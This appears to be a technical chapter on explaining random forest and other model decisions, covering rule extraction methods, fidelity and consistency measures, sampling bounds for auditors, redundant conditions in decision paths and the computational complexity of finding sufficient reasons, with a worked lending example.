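*An Interactive Visual Tool to Enhance Understanding of Random Forest Predictions* (Gurung, Lindgren and Boström, 2020) describes a tool that reduces the reason for one decision to a single new rule. The tool collects the training cases that share leaves with the case in question and trains one small tree on the forest's outputs for them. For one patient in the Pima diabetes data, the reason was a glucose level above 156. The tool can't produce a useful tree if the forest gives all the collected cases the same output, which may well happen with the clearest decisions.

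*SIRUS* (2019) summarises a whole forest as a list of rules. Its trees can split each input at only about ten values, so different trees often contain identical conditions. The method then turns every node into a short rule, ranks the rules by how often they appear and keeps the most frequent. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends the method to numerical outputs and reports accuracy comparable to that of other rule methods, with much shorter and more stable lists. Stability matters for accountability because two auditors who retrain the model on similar data should get much the same rules. However, keeping only the most frequent rules removes anomalous ones by design.

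*Node harvest* (2009) starts with a large pool of nodes, 1,000 in its examples, and selects among them by solving an optimisation problem that gives most of them a weight of zero. The prediction for a new case is a weighted average over the remaining nodes that contain it. Suppose an applicant falls into one node with a default rate of 30% and a weight of 0.6, and another with a default rate of 50% and a weight of 0.4. The predicted risk is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%, which an officer can check by hand.

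SIRUS and node harvest are designed to predict outcomes, not to imitate a particular forest. A lender could use either one as its model, and the rules would then describe that model's decisions exactly. If the lender already uses a different forest, the rules from SIRUS or node harvest might predict defaults well without showing how that forest decides.

### How RuleExplorer chooses 80 rules

The rule matrix by Li and colleagues favours anomalous rules when it selects which ones to display first. The selection works as follows:

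1. The software turns each rule into a row of numbers. A condition on a numerical input becomes a lower and an upper bound, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns to predict a rule's output from its conditions. If it gives the rule's actual output a probability of *p*, the rule's anomaly score is *s* = 1 − *p*. Suppose rules that require no recent default and instalments of 20–35% usually approve, and the regression gives approval a probability of 0.9. A rule with these conditions that rejects has a score of 0.9.
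3. A loss function measures how badly a candidate set of rules imitates the full model. For each training case, the set gives every possible output a score. If *a* is the score of the output that the full model gives and *b* is the highest score of any other output, the loss is max(ξ − (*a* − *b*), 0), where ξ is a safety margin.
4. The software looks for the set with the lowest value of (total loss) − λ × (total anomaly score of the chosen rules). A larger λ favours anomalous rules more strongly.
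5. The set can contain at most 80 rules. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the software solves an easier problem, in which it can include fractions of a rule, and then rounds the result.

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the full model rejects an applicant. If the candidate set scores rejection at 0.8 and approval at 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and the loss is zero. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the output is still right, but the loss is 0.3 because the gap is smaller than the margin. If the scores are 0.4 for rejection and 0.6 for approval, the output is wrong and the loss is 0.7.

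Li and colleagues first chose the margin that gave the highest fidelity with λ at zero. They then adjusted λ to include more anomalous rules while keeping the loss of fidelity within 1%. Including anomalous rules therefore reduced fidelity very little, so fidelity is a poor test of whether a summary contains them.

The anomaly score compares rules only with one another, not with an external standard. If most of the lender's trees had learned the 20% limit, a rule with that limit would have a low score even though it conflicts with the policy. An expert who sorts rules only by anomaly score can therefore miss the most widespread faults.

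Li and colleagues tested the selection on six public datasets, each with a random forest and a boosted model. The software chose 80 rules using the training cases, and the table shows their fidelity on held-out cases.

| Dataset | Possible outputs | Rules in forest | Fidelity of 80 rules | Rules in boosted model | Fidelity of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 2 | 7,085 | 95.4% | 2,126 | 92.5% |
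| Wine quality | 2 | 28,116 | 87.3% | 7,474 | 83.5% |
| Crime | 2 | 12,576 | 91.8% | 4,322 | 91.2% |
| Abalone (a shellfish) | 4 | 23,500 | 83.9% | 11,810 | 89.7% |
| Obesity | 7 | 19,490 | 85.6% | 30,458 | 94.7% |
| Dry beans | 7 | 6,209 | 97.4% | 52,455 | 91.5% |

The number of rules in a model poorly predicts how well 80 of them reproduce its decisions. The largest model had 52,455 rules, and 80 of them (0.15%) gave the same decision as the full model in 91.5% of cases. The boosted wine model had a seventh as many rules but the lowest fidelity of any model.

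RuleExplorer matched or beat the three other methods in every test, though some of its leads were very small. On the credit card forest, it led RuleMatrix by 0.35 percentage points, which is less than one of the roughly 170 applicants in the test set. The selected rules themselves differed more. RuleExplorer's 80 rules had an average anomaly score of 0.131, compared with 0.088 for RuleMatrix and 0.047 for node harvest.

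### What 95% fidelity leaves out

At 95% fidelity, the rules and the model give different outputs for 500 of every 10,000 decisions. At 83.5%, the lowest fidelity in the table, the number rises to 1,650.

How serious the mismatches between the rules and the model are depends on how common each output is. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants and the rules disagree with it on 500. All 500 could be refusals that the rules present as approvals, which would leave half of the refused applicants without an explanation. A summary that approved everyone would already have a fidelity of 90%.

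Something close to this seems to have happened in tests by Alkhatib and colleagues. The Anchors rules for a bank-marketing model had a fidelity of 93% but an F1 score of only 0.48. F1 measures how well the rules reproduce each output, and the paper's figures are consistent with an equal average over the two outputs. On that reading, rules that always gave the more common output would also score 93% and 0.48.

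Faults are likely to be among the mismatches because of how these methods select rules. A method that maximises fidelity with room for 80 rules will usually leave out a rule that settles only five decisions, since it can add at most five matches, while a rule that settles 400 can add up to 400. The most anomalous rule in the bank manager's model covered a single applicant. Many mismatches, though, are probably borderline cases in which the trees' votes were nearly even, rather than faults.

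The lender's policy may not correctly explain all of the 9,500 matches either. For an applicant with a recent default and a new job, it gives the same output as the model but leaves out the employment condition.

A reviewer could examine the mismatches directly, since the software that computes fidelity has already identified them. For the invented lender, that would be more useful than a longer rule list with 96% fidelity.

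### Testing a generalisation from one explanation

People who read a few explanations often form general rules that nobody checks. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) turn such rules into precise statements that a computer can test. One of their models classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

In one positive sentence, "memorable" had the highest SHAP score, 0.48, and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model relies heavily on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for". Zhou and colleagues restated the first claim as a precise rule that every word at least as positive as "memorable" should score 0.48 or more. The rule applied to 1.6% of the words in the data and was true of only 3.1% of those. To make it true about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to −0.01 to 1, which includes words with almost no effect. The second claim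 was true more often, but about a third of the common function words scored outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

Despite the 3.1% figure, the model does respond to most strongly positive words. In a later test, about nine out of ten scored above 0.01, so the direction of the effect generalised even though its size did not. The invented lender's model behaves similarly. Short employment scored 1.5 votes for the refused applicant, but it would score only one if instalments were at 15%.

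Looking at more explanations had limited benefit. Zhou and colleagues drew generalisations from one, ten or thirty sentences, chosen at random or with SP-LIME's selection method. With ten sentences, only one combination of claim and method was right more than 80% of the time. SP-LIME's method found more varied words but under-represented common ones, which usually made the generalisations less accurate.

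Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine rules based on 300 sentences. On 1,910 other sentences, the rules gave a correct score range for 89.4% of the words. But the ranges were so wide that random scores would have fallen inside them about 75% of the time. A few rules can be right about nearly every case if they are vague enough, so evaluations should measure precision as well as correctness.

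The exercise unexpectedly showed that function words tended to have positive scores, apparently because the model judged sentences more negatively when SHAP removed these words and broke the grammar. Someone informally reading a few explanations could easily have missed this.

### Reasons that no recorded case contradicts

An applicant who is refused for having "under two years in the job" may know someone with an even newer job who got a loan. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, try to prevent this. They allow a rule as the reason for one case only if it meets three requirements:

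- The case satisfies the rule's conditions.
- Every recorded case that satisfies them received the same output from the model.
- The rule is simple enough for people to understand.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example of a rule with two conditions, an external risk score below 63 and a revolving debt burden above 73. The rule fits 700 people in a dataset of home equity credit lines that the credit-scoring company FICO released, and the model predicts a high risk of default for all of them. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) suggests that a lender can also use such a rule to find similar past cases to show the applicant.

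To build a rule for the invented refusal, the software looks for the fewest conditions that together exclude every approved applicant. It can start with the refused applicant's own values. "At most one year in the job" still covers some approved applicants with low instalments, and adding "instalments of at least 28%" excludes them. The software then loosens both limits as far as it can without covering anyone the model approved. In the lender's records, the result could be "under two years in the job, instalments above 20%", which covers 140 applicants.

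Rudin and Shaposhnik tried this on 9,871 records from the FICO data with eight types of model. The version for continuous inputs produced rules that, on average, had 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 people. But a tenth of the rules covered 29 people or fewer, which makes them weaker evidence of how the model generally behaves.

The method guarantees that nobody in the records is a counterexample to the rule. This does part of the representativeness check, which ordinary explanations of single decisions leave to the reader. It doesn't guarantee that the model used the conditions in the rule. If the lender happened to refuse all 30 tenants under 25, "tenant, under 25" would be a consistent reason for refusing any of them, even if the model had no information about age or housing. Rudin and Shaposhnik acknowledge this, and call their rules "summary-explanations" to avoid implying that they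 describe how the model works.

Several consistent rules may also fit the same case. A lender could pick the most respectable one, and the applicant would find no exception to it in the records. The rule still needs separate checks for faithfulness and for conformity, since a model can consistently break the policy.

The guarantee also does not extend to people outside the records. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) measured how consistent the rules are when the software finds them using only some of the FICO data. Every rule was fully consistent with the cases used to find it. The table shows the rules' average consistency on the whole dataset of about 10,000 cases.

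| Cases used to find the rule | Consistency on those cases | Consistency on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 70.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 78.7% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 81.9% |
| 7,000 | 100% | 85.0% |

The labels in this test were people's repayment records, not a model's outputs. Two people with identical files can differ in whether they repay, but a model normally gives them the same output, so rules about a model would probably fail less often. The experiment still shows that finding no exceptions in a sample is weak evidence that there are none elsewhere. If the sample is random, mathematical bounds can limit how many exceptions to expect.

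Requiring perfect consistency also tends to produce narrow rules, so Peng and colleagues allow some exceptions, for example by requiring only 85% consistency. *An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025) develops the idea and gives an example in which a fully consistent rule for one person's decision covers 88 people, while a rule for the same decision with 82% consistency covers 2,114.

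The paper describes this level as acceptable for credit decisions and predicts that the larger number will be more convincing. Its experiments measured computing time, coverage and consistency, but not trust. The sample explanations also state what "the model predicts", although the labels again record whether people repaid. A lender that used this wording would present a pattern in its customers' behaviour as a description of its model. The broader rule also has about 380 exceptions, and a refused applicant could reasonably ask what made those people different.

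## Mathematical results: what a few explanations can prove

Suppose a loan officer reads ten explanations and finds nothing wrong. How reassuring that is depends on how common a fault would be and on how the officer picked the cases. If a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, a randomly chosen decision is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* independent random cases all miss the fault is therefore

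(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of decisions affected | Chance that ten cases miss the fault | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The invented lender refuses 90 of its 1,000 applicants against the policy. Even though the fault is this common, a random sample of ten cases would include none of those refusals 39% of the time.

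The formula also gives an upper limit on how common a fault is when none of the checked cases has it. Ten cases without the fault show, with 95% confidence, only that it affects less than about 26% of decisions. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 cases without the fault.

These figures hold only if the officer recognises the fault in every affected case, which is optimistic. For example, the employment condition affected the applicant with both a recent default and a new job, but the tool reported only the default. If explanations reveal a fault in half of the cases it affects, a fault affecting 1% of cases is visible in only 0.5%, so the officer needs 598 cases instead of 299.

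Choosing cases deliberately can help far more than reading a few extra ones. The lender refused 310 people, and 90 of those refusals (29%) conflict with the policy. An officer who reads ten refusals at random has only a 3% chance of missing the fault. If software first compares every decision with the policy, the officer will see the problem in the first mismatch she opens. This works only when the policy is precise enough for a computer to apply.

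Choosing cases deliberately also has drawbacks. Someone who reads only refusals will never find a person whom the model wrongly approved. The formula no longer applies to the model as a whole, so ten clean cases picked for their variety, as SP-LIME picks them, don't justify any percentage claim about the remaining decisions.

### Same reason, same decision

An officer can also look for contradictions between explanations. If "employment under two years" is the reason for one refusal, other applicants with the same reason should be refused too. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) turns this idea into two measures. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's decision on case *x*, *e*(*x*) the explanation for it, and *x′* another case drawn at random from those the model will be used on.

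- **Consistency** is the probability that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that *x′* received the same explanation as *x*.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that the explanation of *x* also applies to *x′*, whatever explanation *x′* received.

Their example is a model that identifies landscapes from photographs. It labels one picture "savannah" because the picture contains a zebra. Consistency concerns the other pictures for which the tool gives a zebra as the explanation. Sufficiency concerns every picture that contains a zebra, including one for which the tool gives a baobab tree as the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues instead use "sufficiency" for a test that changes the inputs of a single case.

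The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the invented lender's tool gives "employment under two years" as the reason for the 90 disputed refusals and for no other decisions. All 90 people were refused, so consistency is 100%. But 200 applicants had been employed for under two years, and the model refused 150 of them, so sufficiency is 75%. An officer who compares only the cases that share an explanation would miss the 50 applicants whom the model did not refuse.

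The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on a model that predicts people's incomes. Anchors gave the same rule as the explanation for 2,364 people in the test data, and the model made the same prediction for all of them. In total, 7,438 people met the rule's conditions, and the model made that prediction for 95% of them.

For a single decision tree explained by its own paths, consistency and sufficiency are equal, because each case follows exactly one path. Shapley values are perfectly consistent because a case's scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two cases with identical scores must have the same output. This rarely helps an officer, since two applicants hardly ever have identical scores.

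Rare repetition also makes these measures hard to estimate, because nobody can tell whether a reason leads to the same decision twice until it has appeared twice. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a sample size proportional to the number of different explanations is enough. With *m* different explanations, *n* ≥ *m* × (12/ε) × log(3/ε) random cases keep the mean squared error of the estimate below ε. If ε is 0.1, this is about 400 cases per different explanation. The proof assumes that the cases come from the population in which the model will be used.

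In one experiment, decision trees explained their own predictions, so the true value of both measures was 1. The estimate was accurate after very few cases for a tree with 64 leaves, but took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9 for a tree with 2,048 leaves. The estimate starts low because an explanation that has appeared only once adds nothing to it. For the same reason, the estimated consistency of Shapley values on the income data was 0.02, although the true figure is 1. Coarse rounding, which made more of the explanations identical, raised the estimate to 0.95.

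If explanations never repeat, no finite sample is large enough to estimate consistency or sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explanation tools for the same model that, with probability 1, give identical explanations on any finite sample. Consistency and sufficiency are both 1 for one tool and both 0.5 for the other. The construction requires infinitely many possible cases, which any model with a continuous input such as income has in principle.

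A good result may also not hold for new customers. When the team split the income data into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other. A lender that enters a new market would have to measure consistency again.

### What an outside auditor can check

Requiring explanations to be identical is too strict for most tools. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg instead ask whether each explanation describes the model correctly in the region it is meant to cover. In their framework, an explanation of case *x* consists of a region *R* that contains *x* and a simple classifier *g* that is meant to approximate the model *f* in *R*. For an Anchors rule, *R* is the set of cases that meet the rule's conditions, and *g* gives all of them the same output. For LIME, *g* is roughly a linear model. Shapley values don't fit the framework because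 they come with no region.

Four quantities follow from this definition:

- The **local loss** of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which *g* and *f* disagree.
- The **explainability loss** is the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
- The **local mass** of an explanation is the share of all cases that fall in its region.
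- The **locality** λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation the tool gives.

The rule "employment under two years, reject" has a local mass of 20% for the invented lender and a local loss of 25%. With γ at 10%, the rule counts as a bad explanation. Adding the condition "instalments above 20%" reduces the local mass to 14% and the local loss to zero.

The auditor in this framework doesn't trust the provider and has no access to the model. The auditor receives only a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, as a consumer group might if its members pooled their letters from a lender. The auditor must use this sample to estimate the explainability loss, with a relative error of at most ε₁ in the threshold γ and an absolute error of at most ε₂ in the estimated share.

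To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from its region, and small regions rarely contain any. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method gets around this. Let ε be the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. For every auditing method there is a model and an explanation tool for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is at most

*c*₀ / (ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε)),

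where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region doubles the data the auditor needs.

The theorem assumes a model with two outputs, a γ below 1/3, tolerances below 1/48 and a λ smaller than ε₂². The data must also have enough continuous variation that each case has at least one input whose exact value almost no other case shares. This is a worst-case result, so some lenders' explanations may be easier to audit.

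There is also a method that succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and uses the cases in one half to test the explanations in the other. Take γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = 0.05. If every region holds at least 20% of cases, the expression comes to 2,400. If the smallest holds one case in a million, it comes to about 400 million. Since this bound depends on the smallest region, it can exaggerate the work when only a few explanations are that narrow.

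Regions this small are easy to produce. Suppose a model has 20 independent inputs, and an explanation restricts each of them to a range that holds half of all cases. The region then contains only (1/2)²⁰ of the cases, or about one in a million. If the explanation restricted only two inputs this way, the region would contain a quarter of the cases. Real inputs are rarely independent, and if high values of one tend to occur with high values of another, the region can contain many more cases.

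A tool can't always avoid the problem by choosing larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation made of a ball and a linear classifier has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1 − *d*), where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that mass is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider Anchors rules auditable for tables with few inputs.

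*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the negative result about small regions. Its theorems apply directly to explanations that predict the same output throughout their region, as Anchors rules do.

An auditor with access to the model doesn't have to wait for suitable cases to turn up. In the example with 20 inputs, the auditor can draw each input from its permitted range and run the model on the result. If 59 such cases all agree with the explanation, its local loss is below 5% with 95% confidence, however small the region is. Collecting 59 cases from the same region by random sampling would take about 62 million applicants.

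Drawing the inputs separately is correct here only because they are independent. With real data, it could create an impossible person, such as an unmarried husband, of the kind Yu and colleagues used background rules to exclude. The auditor would then need to know something about the population as well as the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave open exactly what kind of access would be enough.

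### What an explanation rules out

Even a correct explanation may reveal very little about other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares what someone knows before and after receiving an explanation. Beforehand, the officer knows the model's decision on one applicant and perhaps the type of model. Many different models are consistent with those facts. The explanation is informative if, for some lists of other applicants, it rules out a pattern of decisions that was possible before.

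For a decision tree of unlimited depth, an Anchors rule with a precision below 100% is never informative in this sense. Suppose the officer learns that "employment under two years, reject" is correct for exactly 75% of the applicants it covers. For any list of other applicants, however long, and any pattern of approvals and rejections among them, a deep enough tree can put each applicant in a separate tiny leaf with the required decision and still reject 75% of all applicants employed for under two years. The officer therefore can't exclude any combination of decisions for the applicants on the list.

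Günther and colleagues prove the same for Shapley values, and for counterfactuals that can be any case with a different outcome. The results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the regions of the Anchors rules don't overlap.

Three things can make an explanation informative:

- The officer knows that the tree has at most a certain depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can't give every applicant a separate one.
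- The Anchors rule has a precision of exactly 100%, which settles the decision for everyone it covers.
- The counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest case with a different outcome, so that every closer case must have the same outcome as the applicant. Practical tools search for a close case and don't offer this guarantee.

The theorems assume that inputs are continuous and can take any combination of values, and that explanations are computed without error. They also use a strict definition, under which an explanation counts only if it excludes something with certainty. An officer who knows that the model refuses 75% of people in new jobs can predict most of those decisions, but the figure has no value under this definition. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments for future work.

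The sampling calculation at the start of this section is an argument of that kind, and it holds for a tree of any depth. Because the cases are chosen at random, the officer can be 95% confident after 299 cases without a fault that a fault affects less than 1% of decisions, but still cannot be certain about the next applicant.

### Unnecessary conditions on a decision path

A decision path might seem safe from these problems, since everyone who meets its conditions gets the same output from that tree. But the path can include conditions that the output didn't need. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, take an example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. It has four paths:

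- long message: skip
- short message, new thread: read
- short message, follow-up, unknown author: skip
- short message, follow-up, known author: read

For a short follow-up message from a known author, the tree predicts "read", and the path gives three conditions. The tree would also predict "read" if the message started a new thread. The condition "follow-up" is on the path only because the tree has to test the thread before it can test the author.

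Tree A of the invented lender has the same flaw. It rejected the first applicant through the path "no recent default, employment under two years". It also rejects everyone with a recent default, so "no recent default" contributed nothing to the rejection. An officer reading the full path might wonder why a clean record counted against the applicant.

Removing such conditions from a path is straightforward:

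1. Drop one condition.
2. Look through the tree for a path to a different output that is compatible with the conditions that remain.
3. If there is none, leave the condition out. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat with the next condition.

In Tree A, the only path to approval requires at least two years in the job. "No recent default" can therefore be dropped, because "employment under two years" rules out approval by itself. The employment condition has to stay, because "no recent default" alone is compatible with approval.

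Izza and colleagues prove that this kind of clean-up takes polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. In practice the time was negligible. One path may contain several minimal reasons, and the order in which the software drops conditions can affect which one it finds.

Many of the conditions on a tree's path can be unnecessary. In a published tree for judging tic-tac-toe positions, one path had five conditions when two were enough, even though the program that produced the tree was designed to find small, readable ones. Izza and colleagues also prove that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has paths with arbitrarily many more conditions than necessary.

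Their results assume that each node tests one input, that every case fits exactly one path, and that every path fits at least one case. Some published trees break the last two assumptions. The method also treats all combinations of inputs as possible, so background knowledge of the kind Yu and colleagues used could shorten some reasons further.

Even a shortened path explains only one tree's vote, not the decision of the whole forest.

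### Computing reasons for one decision and for a whole model

The clean-up procedure finds a reason from which nothing more can be removed, but a different reason may be shorter. Finding the shortest one can be much harder. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard this is for single decisions and for whole models.

For one decision, they look for the same kind of guaranteed reason as Yu and colleagues do, and call it a sufficient reason. For the first applicant, it is employment and instalments. A sufficient reason for the whole model is a set of inputs that gives this guarantee for every possible case, so for the invented lender it must also include recent default.

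The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest such set.

| Model | For one decision | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Every known method for solving an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, and to remain hard even with a machine that solves NP-complete problems instantly.

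A whole decision tree is easier to explain than one of its decisions because there are fewer candidate explanations. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one minimal set of inputs that is sufficient for all cases, so software can find it by discarding unneeded inputs in any order. A single decision, however, can have an enormous number of minimal reasons. If a model approves anyone who ticks at least ten of 20 boxes, any ten boxes are a complete reason for approving an applicant who ticks all 20. That approval therefore has 184,756 minimal reasons, all of equal length.

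The two kinds of reason also differ in how useful they are to an expert. The answer for the lender's whole model is "default, employment and instalments". It doesn't include limits or the values that lead to refusal, so an officer can't compare it with the policy's 35% limit. It can show that the model uses employment, which the policy doesn't mention. It can also show that the model doesn't use an input directly. If age is missing from the set, changing only an applicant's age never changes the decision, although another input might still act as a proxy for it.

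These comparisons assume yes-or-no inputs, though many of the results extend to numeric ones. They also treat every combination of inputs as possible. They describe the worst case, so a particular decision may still have a short reason that software can find in a second.

An input also has to stay in the set for the whole model if it matters in even one conceivable case. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that this set often contains nearly all the inputs. They study a version that allows exceptions. For one decision, it uses the probability that a random case gets the same output when it has the same values for the chosen inputs. For the whole model, it uses the average of this probability over all cases.

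In the lender's records, the model refuses 31% of all applicants, but only 210 (23%) of the 900 who have no recent default. The first refused applicant is one of those 900, so adding this true fact about the applicant makes the refusal less predictable. Software that adds or removes one input at a time can therefore go wrong, because a step that looks bad at first may turn out to be necessary.

This can't happen with the average over all cases. Two random applicants get the same decision with probability 0.31² + 0.69², or 57%. If they match on whether they have a recent default, the probability rises to 68%. Matching on more inputs cannot lower it. Bassan, Huang and Katz use this property to show that an algorithm can find a minimal set for the whole model in polynomial time, even for forests and neural networks, if the average covers only a fixed collection of recorded cases. The equivalent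 task for one decision is still NP-hard.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that when there are many inputs, a fixed collection covers a negligible share of the possible cases, so the result may miss combinations that matter elsewhere. Their method considers all possible cases. The user sets a limit of *k* inputs, and with high probability the method returns a set whose average is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible.

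The running time grows moderately with the total number of inputs but steeply with *k*. It depends on (*ck*/ε)^*k*, where *c* is the largest number of values an input can take. With four values per input and a margin of 0.1, this is about 1.7 million for sets of three inputs and 320 billion for sets of five. The guarantee also requires that the inputs are independent and that each has a limited number of values, all of which occur. A lender would have to divide income into bands, and income and instalments are unlikely to be independent. In experiments on neural networks, the method found the best set more often than one that added inputs one at a time, especially for larger sets.

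Whole models can be harder to explain than single cases when explanations are judged by their length instead of the time they take to compute. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that, for a given length, explanations of single cases are on average at least as accurate as one explanation of the whole model. The length needed for a whole model can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, while the length needed for a single case grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. These growth rates assume that the model's output changes gradually, which isn't true of decision trees because their output jumps at each threshold.

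Koriche and Bounia's method works without access to the model's internals, but it has to run the model on pairs of cases it chooses, which share some values and differ in others. Outsiders can usually collect random examples at most. No comparably fast method is known that uses only random examples to solve the closely related problem of learning which few inputs determine an output.
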